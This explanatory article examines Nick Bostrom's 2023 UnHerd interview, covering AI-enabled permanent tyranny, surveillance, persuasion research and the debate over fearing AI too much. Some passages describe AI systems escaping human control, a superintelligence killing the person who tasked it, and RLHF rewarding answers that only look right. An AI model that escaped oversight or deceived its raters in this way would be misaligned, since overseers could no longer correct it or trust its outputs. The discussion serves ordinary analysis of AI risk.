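# Nick Bostrom's 2023 UnHerd interview on AI and tyranny

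## What was the interview, and what was said in it?

UnHerd's *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023) is a video interview in which Florence Read, a presenter for the British online magazine, questioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom about artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom spent most of the interview on the dangers of AI, including the risk that a government could use it to make itself impossible to overthrow. Near the end, he also worried that public fear of AI might grow until nobody ever built advanced AI. That remark drew most of the attention, and some commentators took it as a recantation, since Bostrom was known for warning about AI.

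Bostrom, a Swede, was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He had founded the institute in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about what might happen if people built an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The journalist Tom Ough, in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), recounts that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book and that Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Oxford had frozen the institute's hiring in late 2020, and it closed the institute in April 2024, five months after the video of the interview came out.

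Read came to the subject as a generalist. According to the HowTheLightGetsIn festival's biography, *Florence Read*, she had covered topics from psychedelic research to the war in Ukraine, and had interviewed the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. She asked a layperson's questions, which is partly why she and Bostrom spent so much of the interview on definitions.

The interview took place in an eventful year for AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the transcript that UnHerd published, Bostrom remarks on how far public discussion had moved in only six to twelve months. He put this down mainly to people seeing for themselves how much each GPT model improved on the last. His next book, *Deep Utopia*,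 came out in March 2024 and covered a different subject, how people would live if technology solved their practical problems. He discussed its themes that August in *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast.

### The video and the printed version

UnHerd published a video of the interview on 10 November and an edited transcript, under Read's byline, on 12 November. The transcript was titled "Will AI lead to tyranny?", which turned the assertion in the video's title into a question. Longterm Wiki's *Nick Bostrom has argued* has a copy of the transcript, whose header also includes the line "We are entering an age of existential risk" and a reading time of nine minutes.

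UnHerd's editors cut several passages from the published transcript that people later argued about. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), a long commentary by a writer who covers AI every week, reprints a fuller transcript of the video's closing part that another commentator, Jordan Chase-Young, had posted on Twitter. In one of the cut passages, Bostrom compares public concern about AI to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can steer finely. In another, he imagines an orthodoxy hostile to AI taking hold permanently, through the same sort of lock-in that surveillance, propaganda and censorship could produce. (Lock-in means that a social or political arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it.) The editors also cut the exchange in which Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk and he began his answer with "Yeah".

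The last of these cuts makes one of Bostrom's replies look unprompted. On video, Read suggested that "the doomerist work is done", and Bostrom replied that the best level of concern was still slightly above the current one. ("Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction.) In print, nearly the same words come directly after his worry about a stampede against AI.

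On video, Bostrom said that the new attention to risk might go too far, then immediately called that attention "welcome" because people had neglected the subject for decades. The printed sentence keeps the warning but omits that he welcomed the attention, so the editors did not simply remove the parts that sounded like second thoughts.

### The running order

The printed conversation opens with the meaning of existential risk and then turns to the shift in public opinion. Mowshowitz noted roughly when each subject in the middle of the video came up.

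| Time in the video | Subject | In UnHerd's print version |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:50 | Fast takeoff | Not by name; there is an answer on how soon human control might fail |
| About 12:30 | Open-source models | No |
| About 14:00 | Surveillance by a central power | Yes |
| About 17:00 | AI strengthening existing power structures, tyrannies included | In brief |
| About 20:00 | Alignment | Yes |
| About 22:00 | Western liberal values against the utilitarianism one might expect of an AI | Only a general question about ideological division |
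| About 26:00 | Who gets superintelligence first; military uses | No |
| Roughly the last fifth | The tragedy of never building advanced AI; overshoot; regret; which technologies should come first | Yes, without the exchange on regret |

Bostrom still expected a takeoff that was fast by most people's standards, meaning a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He said that users of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, would remove whatever safeguards the developers had put in. He used "overshoot" to mean people becoming more concerned about AI than is best. In the extreme case, nobody would ever develop the technology.

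Mowshowitz thought UnHerd's title was "very much not a central description" of the talk, and his timestamps support him. Surveillance and entrenched power take up roughly minutes 14 to 20 of a talk that must have run past half an hour, since he places the 26-minute mark well before the final fifth. The title misrepresents Bostrom's certainty more than his subject. In the printed text, he says that a sufficiently powerful regime "might" adopt such tools and "perhaps" make itself immune to overthrow, whereas the title uses "will". UnHerd (2023) had been more careful when announcing the video, listing extinction, the risk of government surveillance, and the use of AI for humanity's benefit.

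Still, the editors did not pluck tyranny from a stray remark. Bostrom brought it up in his first answer.

### What counts as an existential risk

Read first asked Bostrom what he meant by the term. He replied that it covers ways that "the human story could end prematurely". Extinction is the obvious one, but humanity could also get permanently stuck in a state far worse than what was possible. His example was a global totalitarian surveillance regime that nobody could ever overthrow.

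Bostrom had worked out the idea of existential risk two decades earlier. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). His examples of endurable risks were a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). His examples of terminal risks included a fatal crash (personal) and a genocide (local). He called a risk "existential" if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

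Under this definition, whether a disaster counts as existential depends largely on whether its damage is permanent. Bostrom told Read that civilisations have fallen before, and that if the present one collapsed completely, another might rise hundreds or thousands of years later. Such a collapse could therefore kill most people alive and still fall outside the definition. In the 2002 paper, he applied the same reasoning to a Nazi-style Reich. If it lasted a decade, it would be "extremely horrible" but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A permanent, worldwide Reich would be an existential catastrophe because it would close off every later chance of something better.

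A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post pointed out how odd this can look. A synthetic pandemic that kills 99% of the population is not by itself an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild, while a permanent regime that forbids superintelligence could be one even if it came about without a disaster.

Under the definition, a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovers, and Bostrom's "perhaps" in the interview reflected real uncertainty about recovery. In 2002 he pointed out that modern civilisation may have used up the easily reached resources that a successor would need to rebuild. The definition also depends on a value judgement. He told Read that a lasting dictatorship would qualify if it were "sufficiently bad", and in the paper he conceded that some of his categories are unusable until one has decided what a desirable future is. Two people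 could agree on every fact about a stable world government and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

### Alignment

In the tyranny scenario, AI does what the people in charge want. Read later asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, could become a bad actor without any human pushing it. Bostrom called this "the separate alignment problem". He was impatient with people who feud over which of the two dangers deserves attention, and said both do.

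Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend. When Read suggested that the remedy was to build in an ethical code, Bostrom distinguished the difficult technical problem of steering a system towards any chosen goal from the question of which goal to choose. Progress on steering does not answer that question, and may make it more pressing, because a perfectly aligned system would reliably carry out a dictator's aims. Bostrom had considered a version of this in 2002, when he imagined a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and selected its goals.

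Bostrom told Read that the hard part of the technical problem is working out whether a method that works today would still work once the system was smarter than the people using it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, shows why it might not. Ough credits two former researchers at Bostrom's institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, with helping to create the method, and says it underlies every major language model. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once they cannot, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one, so training teaches the system to give answers that look right. Bostrom did not use this example, but it fits the situation he described, in which people no longer understand what a system is doing,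 why, or what is going on inside it. He wanted a method that would hold up at "arbitrarily high levels of intelligence".

He added that "we might need to get that right on the first try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here might leave nobody able to learn from it. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom had imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. He stated that the story assumes the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to do this. Someone who doubts that intelligence brings power so readily can accept the rest of his account of alignment and still expect more than one try.

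Bostrom would not say with any confidence how much time there was to find a method. He saw no obvious barrier that would necessarily stop systems from escaping human control within a year or two, though he did not call that the most likely outcome. This was partly because abilities can arrive suddenly. He described "grokking", in which a model improves slowly by memorising examples, then learns the underlying principle and improves sharply. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, developers who plan to wait for warning signs before fixing their methods may see very few.

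For the nearer term, Bostrom put some hope in testing models before release to check that they would not help people make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He noted that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for about half a year and used some of that time for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The delay and the testing were voluntary. Such testing also differs in kind from the safeguard he was asking for, because it depends on people recognising dangerous outputs.

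### Shared benefits and digital minds

Read asked how anyone could agree on principles for AI in so divided a world. Bostrom suggested that people should affirm, "even if it's toothless", that AI ought ultimately to benefit all sentient life, and work out the details as they go. He argued that sharing the benefits is fair because everyone will bear some of the risk of a transition to superintelligence, whether they want to or not, and so should stand to gain something if it goes well. He did not say who would distribute the benefits, or what would make the companies and governments that own the systems agree to share them.

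He wanted the principle to extend beyond living humans to animals, many of which people treat very badly, and to digital minds, meaning AI systems that might come to have moral status, so that how people treat them would matter for their own sake. He said the capacity to suffer might be enough for moral status. But he thought even a system that was not conscious might have it on other grounds, namely having goals, a conception of itself as persisting through time, and the ability to form reciprocal relationships with humans and other beings. This test is broader than sentience, which puts it slightly at odds with his own slogan, which promises benefits only to sentient life.

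Bostrom wanted this subject to become a mainstream concern, not just a topic for philosophy seminars. He could imagine a dystopia in which most minds were digital and horribly oppressed, with humans in the role of the pigs in *Animal Farm*, and he saw this as one way a dystopia could be created. He told Read that sympathy for digital minds would not come easily, since people already find it hard to feel enough for animals, which have eyes and faces and can squeak.

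## How could AI make a tyranny permanent?

Bostrom told Read that governments have been able to collect phone calls and social media posts in bulk for a couple of decades, but could do little with them. They could map who was talking to whom. To find out what one person thought, they had to have an analyst read that person's emails, and no state can employ an analyst for every citizen.

AI removes the shortage. In UnHerd's transcript, the rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

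1. A state with access to everyone's communications runs sentiment analysis on them (software that judges the attitude a text expresses). It can then estimate what each citizen thinks of the government or its leader.
2. It sends each citizen a persuasive message written for that person, where a normal campaign would send everybody the same one.
3. It adds facial recognition, gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk) and card payments, and feeds everything into one giant model. The model can estimate what each person is doing, whom they know and what they intend to do.
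4. A sufficiently powerful regime that does all this might become immune to overthrow.

Bostrom called it "likely" that AI would greatly increase the power of central authorities to track what people think and say, but he called a permanent tyranny only a possibility. He started with a regime that was already powerful, so he discussed how a tyranny might keep power but said little about how one would gain it.

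Bostrom left the last step mostly unexplained. Presumably the idea is that a revolt needs discontented people to find one another and act together before the police reach them. A government that can see discontent forming can arrest the organisers early, and everyone who knows this has a reason to keep quiet.

Read also asked about deepfakes, or realistic fake videos. Bostrom thought a society could in principle adjust to them, but he worried that they would arrive together with persuasion bots, addictive AI companions, mass surveillance and perhaps mass censorship.

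### Can AI read opinions for the state?

The best-documented attempt is in China and concerns minority languages. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that China's automated censorship relies on models that work in Chinese. Commercial models such as DeepSeek handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean badly, because companies see little profit in serving a few million speakers in a country of 1.4 billion. Millions of people therefore post in languages that the automated censors cannot filter. In those languages, the state still faces the shortage of readers that Bostrom describes, and the market will not fix it.

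The Chinese state is paying to fix it. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which builds language models in those four languages. Its researchers study how to monitor online opinion and sentiment from the text, pictures, emoticons and videos people post. Their ultimate goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that combines monitoring with early warning and decision-making. They also want to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

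All this is good evidence of what the state wants and is building, but weaker evidence of what it can already do. Ryan and colleagues report that the government is testing such analysis in some cases, but their account of the laboratory doesn't include any measure of how accurately its models judge people's opinions. They call their evidence "necessarily partial" because China is so closed. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report.

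Chinese censorship also still relies on people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content censors. They concluded that AI now does much of the censoring, deleting banned material within seconds, while people supply the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks. They expect this dependence on people to shrink.

Other evidence comes from people trying to sell monitoring tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users drafted sales pitches and debugged code for a tool that monitored social media. The tool ran on non-OpenAI models, and its operators claimed that it was for the Chinese security forces. OpenAI later reported that such users typically wanted help designing or promoting these tools, and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. The sales pitches show that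 the sellers expected to find a buyer, but not that the tool worked.

Governments may not need Bostrom's giant model to repress people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, traces anticipatory repression and similar effects to recurring choices, such as pooling data on a mass scale and leaving gaps in oversight. These patterns did not correspond neatly to the type of government, and they did not depend on advanced or accurate AI.

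That result supports Bostrom's claim about power more than his claim about permanence. People who believe the state is watching may keep quiet even if the software misreads them. But to stay in power permanently, a regime needs software that correctly identifies the few people who are plotting against it.

### Does tailored persuasion work?

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, chatted for an average of seven turns and nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

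To test tailoring, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial rating and explanation of it. They also trained some models on data that included nine more facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.

| What was varied | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation without personalisation | 8.5 |
| Adding personalisation | +0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
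| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | +3.50 |
| The most persuasive combination | 15.9 in total |

Personalisation therefore increased the effect by about a twentieth, and no version of it added more than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive combination, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since one model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

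Bostrom presented tailoring as the new danger, so this counts against the second step as he put it, but not against AI propaganda in general. In the most persuasive combination, a single conversation moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

A real surveillance state would also differ from the experiment, mostly in ways that favour the state. It could use years of private messages to tailor its arguments to each person, while the researchers had only a short profile. It could repeat the conversation every day and censor the replies. The experiment tested several of the most advanced models of May 2025, but much stronger ones exist now. But shifting a survey answer about a policy is easier than making someone loyal to a government they hate. The state also wouldn't have the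 only persuasive models. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in persuasiveness. Dissidents could use one too, provided they could still reach an audience.

A company with ties to the Chinese government, GoLaxy, has apparently tried something close to Bostrom's second step. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that two Vanderbilt professors analysed nearly 400 pages of documents about the company and found evidence that it had run AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan to shape opinion and suppress dissent. According to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*, the company harvests data and builds "precision profiles" of its targets. The British experiment gives some reason to doubt that these profiles made the propaganda more effective.

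### What else would a permanent regime need?

Even if all of this worked, a government that can read and sway its citizens could still fall to a coup, a reforming heir or a stronger neighbour. Permanence is also hard to achieve because even a small yearly risk adds up. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

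According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a regime seeking permanent rule would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours calls this "a tall order" and notes that no totalitarian state has come close, but it sees some chance that AI and other new technologies will make it achievable. Surveillance helps mainly with eliminating internal resistance.

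Soldiers and police are a harder problem for a ruler than ordinary citizens, because they have the weapons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways they restrain a government. They can refuse orders, and they can overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to them or to the people they come from. Automated policing and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. This probably matters more than surveillance, because a regime whose soldiers will not fire is in trouble even if it monitors them closely.

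The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, called succession after a ruler's death the key to a totalitarian state's longevity. He reasoned that such a state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences to keep up with freer rivals, and that these influences may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and the great political danger was movement towards a world government, which would remove the rivals.

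AI might supply part of the technological solution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a regime that saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Each copy would start with the same loyalty, whereas human supporters change their minds over time and their children may never have agreed with them. But someone would still have to give the copies orders, and a human heir might order reforms. The succession problem would be solved only if the system served the founder's aims and ignored the heir's.

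A perfectly loyal model is also possible only if someone has solved alignment, which Bostrom discussed separately in the interview. If a dictator automates the army before then, the machines might rebel, just as generals might.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents can cross borders, break laws and act seditiously, and a state cannot track them down as it would a human suspect. Automation also leaves the regime with more unemployed and angry citizens. The first point is strong if AI agents remain hard to control, but it fails if a regime can make its own agents loyal and shut others out. The second is weaker. Angry citizens have usually had power over governments because governments needed them as workers and soldiers, and automation would reduce both needs.

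A national tyranny could be safe from its own people for a long time and still not be permanent, because better surveillance at home does not by itself stop another country from invading or from growing richer and stronger. That is why Bostrom's first answer to Read described a *global* regime, and why his later remark about "some sufficiently powerful regime" does not quite describe a permanent one.

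### The "freedom tag"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom had already described a surveillance system more intrusive than anything he mentioned to Read, as a possible defence against dangerous technologies. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

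Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating. His main example was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics happens not to allow this, but he thought biotechnology might one day offer something similar.

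The argument for surveillance is that nothing else would work if mass destruction became easy. Censorship would fail because other people would rediscover the method. Nobody could confiscate materials as common as glass and metal. Punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. To stop all of them in advance, the state would have to watch everybody.

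Bostrom illustrated this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. He calculated that monitoring all of humanity would cost about US$140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

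The machinery is the same as in the interview: AI gets through the material that human analysts never could. Bostrom knew in 2019 where it could lead. He wrote that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a pernicious ideology ever captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In a note, he even imagined an AI police force that could crush any resistance, and robots that made workers unnecessary, so that a ruler could kill much of the population without fear of revolt or economic collapse. (He thought that the same technologies would usually leave the ruler with less reason to do so.)

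He left open whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He offered the argument as one consideration in favour of surveillance, said almost nothing about the well-known objections, and declined to judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall. He had in mind only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns.

But a panopticon that can do this can also be used for much else, and the danger is greater because a state could not build one in the few days after somebody posts a recipe for a plague. Bostrom therefore considered building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admitted that such "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. As a safeguard, he suggested designing the system to run only with the permission of several independent parties. He did not claim to know how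 likely this was to work.

Louis Anslow attacked the idea in The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, an article mostly about the interview's closing remarks. He wrote that Bostrom had floated mass surveillance to prevent dangerous AI development and had joked that the name "freedom tag" might reduce public opposition. Anslow thought such proposals to save people from dystopia would themselves make a good episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong.

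Some of this misdescribes the paper. The tag is chiefly a defence against individuals and small groups with weapons of mass destruction. AI comes up mainly as something that states and other developers might race to build, and Bostrom doubted that watching citizens would do much about races between states. He also gave the opposite reason for the name, saying it sounds Orwellian to remind readers how else people could use the system. "Proposals" is also too strong, though Anslow was not alone in reading the paper that way. Discussing the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its writer conceded having been "a little sloppy" in describing Bostrom's position. Bostrom did invite the reading by stating, in his summary for policymakers, that a general defence against dangerous inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

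In the paper, Bostrom concedes more than he answers on the main point, that the cure could itself be a dystopia. He replies that the risk might be worth taking if the alternative is devastation, and that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a black ball is. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time, and warned against basing policy on extreme cases.

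Bostrom's own definitions create a further difficulty. In the paper, "devastation" can mean the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Those would be among the worst events in history, but humanity could recover from them, whereas it could not recover from a permanent global tyranny. For the milder disasters that the paper covers, the freedom tag would therefore reduce the risk of a recoverable disaster but add some risk of permanent tyranny.

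## Why did Bostrom worry that fear of AI could go too far?

The freedom tag was meant to defend against technologies that humanity would be better off without. Near the end of the interview, Bostrom worried about the opposite mistake, in which people become so afraid of a technology they need that they never build it.

Bostrom told Read that it would be "tragic" if nobody ever developed advanced AI, because he thought all the paths to really great futures led through superintelligence. He considered that outcome unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He still wanted public concern to rise slightly, because he thought AI was more dangerous than most people realised, and then to stop rising.

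Bostrom feared a stigma so strong that nobody could say anything positive about AI, followed by something close to a permanent ban. He called this a "permafrost". He was not objecting to regulation in general. In the same conversation, he said he hoped companies would test their next models before release and that humanity had to be "super-careful" about the transition to superintelligence.

Under his definition of existential risk, a permanent ban would be a catastrophe if every great future requires superintelligence. He did not defend that assumption to Read. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, and he gave disease, poverty and ageing as examples. This is a reason to think superintelligence could bring about a great future, but a much weaker reason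 to think nothing else could, as his claim about "all the paths" requires.

### How could a scare become permanent?

Bostrom worried partly about herd behaviour, picturing "a big stampede to say negative things about AI". Presumably the danger is that each new critic makes it harder for the next person to disagree, so that nobody can stop concern about AI from rising past the best level.

In the fuller transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he also suggests plotting how far the public and policymakers had shifted over the past year and imagining the same shift in each of the next few years. By then, he says, "we'll pretty much be there", with a kind of permanent ban. UnHerd's editors cut the extrapolation but kept his mention of a ban, so people who read only the printed version didn't see how he got to it.

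One year is weak evidence of a trend, particularly the year after ChatGPT's release. Public moods also tend to pass, and a ban that ended when the mood did would only delay AI. Bostrom needed a reason why fear of AI might last, and he took it from his discussion of surveillance. AI-run surveillance, propaganda and censorship might make permanent whatever view of AI was orthodox in five or ten years.

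A government could use AI to enforce a ban on more advanced AI. Software that reads and censors citizens' messages falls far short of superintelligence, so a government could keep using it while banning superintelligence. But that government would have strong reasons to keep improving the software that kept it in power. A ban in one country would also not be enough, because another country could build superintelligence. A permafrost therefore needs most of what a permanent tyranny needs, including worldwide reach, as well as rulers who are content to leave AI at its current level.

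### Which technology should come first?

Read asked whether humanity was damned either way. Bostrom hoped not, but said he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. Otherwise, humanity would have to survive advanced synthetic biology, then advanced molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), and then AI, any of which might kill everyone. If AI came first and humanity survived it, he thought AI would "handle" the biotech and nanotech risks, so humanity would have to get through one great danger instead of three.

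Bostrom had made nearly the same argument in 2003, though nanotechnology was the only other danger he weighed against superintelligence. If superintelligence is feasible, he wrote, somebody will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble. Developing superintelligence first might let humanity avoid a second gamble on nanotechnology. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

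Bostrom gave no figures in either place. The ones below are illustrative and assume that a successful superintelligence would remove the other two risks completely.

| Assumed risk of existential catastrophe | Total risk if AI comes last | Total risk if AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% from each technology, whenever it arrives | 27.1% | 10% |
| 5% each from synthetic biology and nanotechnology; 25% from AI now, 10% from AI later | 18.8% | 25% |

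In the first row, humanity's chance of surviving all three technologies is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a risk of 27.1%. AI is equally dangerous early or late, so waiting has no benefit. In the second row, delay makes AI safer, so waiting is the better choice. With those figures for the other two technologies, this holds as long as waiting lowers the risk from AI from 25% to below about 17%.

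The best order also depends on how dangerous AI is today. If the other two technologies carry a risk of 5% each and AI carries only 10%, waiting would gain almost nothing even if it made AI perfectly safe, because the other two together carry a risk of 9.75%. Two people can therefore agree about biotechnology and about the proportion by which a delay would reduce AI's risk, but disagree about the order because one of them is more afraid of AI.

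So a lot depends on what a delay would achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Bostrom's preference for AI first was easier to defend when he gave the interview than it is now.

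Bostrom admitted to Read that the real picture was "more complicated", since people need time to prepare for AI. A short delay also differs from the "AI last" column, because it exposes humanity to the other dangers for a few more years without forcing it to get through all of them first. Waiting another year makes sense if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that everything else adds that year. Bostrom came close to this reasoning when he told Read to ask which technologies to speed up or slow down, rather than whether a technology is good or bad.

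The assumption that AI would deal with the other dangers is weaker than the table makes it look. If AI removed only one of them, the 10% in the first row would become 19%. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz accepts that AGI could help with other risks, but he thinks current AI makes them worse and will keep doing so until roughly when AGI arrives. If so, speeding up AI also brings dangerous biotechnology closer, and the two do not arrive one after the other.

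The table also leaves out the option of never building AI. On the figures in its second row, that would be the safest choice, with a risk of 9.75%. The 2003 paper could ignore this option because it assumed that superintelligence was probably coming anyway. Bostrom could not assume that in 2023, because he was worried that it might never come. To reject the option, he has to count the loss of the great futures as a catastrophe in itself, so the argument about order cannot replace his claim that all good paths run through superintelligence.

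### Too much fear or too little?

*Bostrom Goes Unheard* collects replies to the interview from several people who worry about extinction. They mostly agreed that a permanent halt would be terrible. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for some of the bleakest warnings about AI. He quoted his own 2022 statement that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value.

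Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom and thought underreaction was "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". When people ask him to describe a realistic future where humanity survives, he usually includes some overreaction, because societies are clumsy and one that avoided disaster would probably have taken too long to develop AI. He wondered whether Bostrom thought hardware and software were easy to regulate or the risk from superintelligence was fairly low.

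Part of this disagreement comes from a misreading. Bensinger paraphrased Bostrom as fearing "a strong chance" of overreaction, when Bostrom had called it unlikely. Bostrom also agreed that people were not yet worried enough, but he wanted only slightly more worry, while Bensinger wanted far more. Mowshowitz attributed this difference mainly to their views on how hard it would be to stop AI, and secondly to Bensinger's very high estimate of the risk if AGI arrives soon. The illustrative figures fit this explanation, since waiting looks better the more dangerous AI is now.

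Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent halt above 1%, and below 10% if AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation lasts at least a few more decades. That is compatible with "unlikely", and he agreed that a small chance of something so bad deserves attention. But he would choose a permanent halt over the risks he saw in going ahead. He would accept a risk of extinction of more than 2%, but far less than 50%, to get AGI.

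Mowshowitz was also sceptical of lock-in. He thought Bostrom was used to reasoning about permanent equilibria, and doubted that a society's choices usually bind it for so long. A commenter under his post argued more bluntly that humanity has a thousand years to correct the mistake if it is too cautious, whereas nobody can correct an alignment failure that kills everyone. The commenter added that the past century's many social shifts gave little reason to expect people to stay stuck without AI forever.

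Bostrom had two possible reasons to worry that fear of AI could go too far. He had told Read that civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years, which is a good reason not to delay AI that long but no reason to refuse a delay of ten or twenty years. His other reason was that AI-run censorship and propaganda, which earlier societies did not have, could lock in excessive fear. His worry depends mostly on this second reason, because without lock-in, going too far would cause a delay, perhaps a very harmful one, that people could end when they changed their minds.

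Another commenter argued that most other existential risks have other remedies, so only the extra protection that AI provides should count in its favour. Self-sufficient colonies away from Earth, for example, would let humanity survive an engineered pandemic or runaway nanotechnology, though no such colony exists yet. The argument makes waiting look less risky but does not reverse the order on its own. If such remedies halved both risks in the first row of the table, the total for AI last would fall from 27.1% to 18.8%, still well above 10%.

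Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to the idea of a best level of concern, arguing that no "single big dial" runs from too little reaction to too much. He expected society to underreact and overreact at the same time, taking dramatic steps that do little good while neglecting simple ones that would help a great deal.

Bostrom partly accepts this. He compared public concern to a wrecking ball because nobody can aim it, and he wanted separate decisions about separate technologies. But "the optimal level of concern" still treats concern as one quantity, when people fear different things about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A frightened public could demand strict rules against human misuse while paying almost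 no attention to alignment. Mowshowitz drew a useful conclusion from this, that the better a society aims its response, the less fear it needs to be safe.

### Has the trend continued?

US policy soon moved in the opposite direction. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. By the middle of 2026 he had moved back a little towards oversight. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review.

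Public concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022 and 52% in 2023, so Bostrom was right about the jump. The share was still 52% in 2026, though three more years of growth at the same rate would have taken it to 94%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%.

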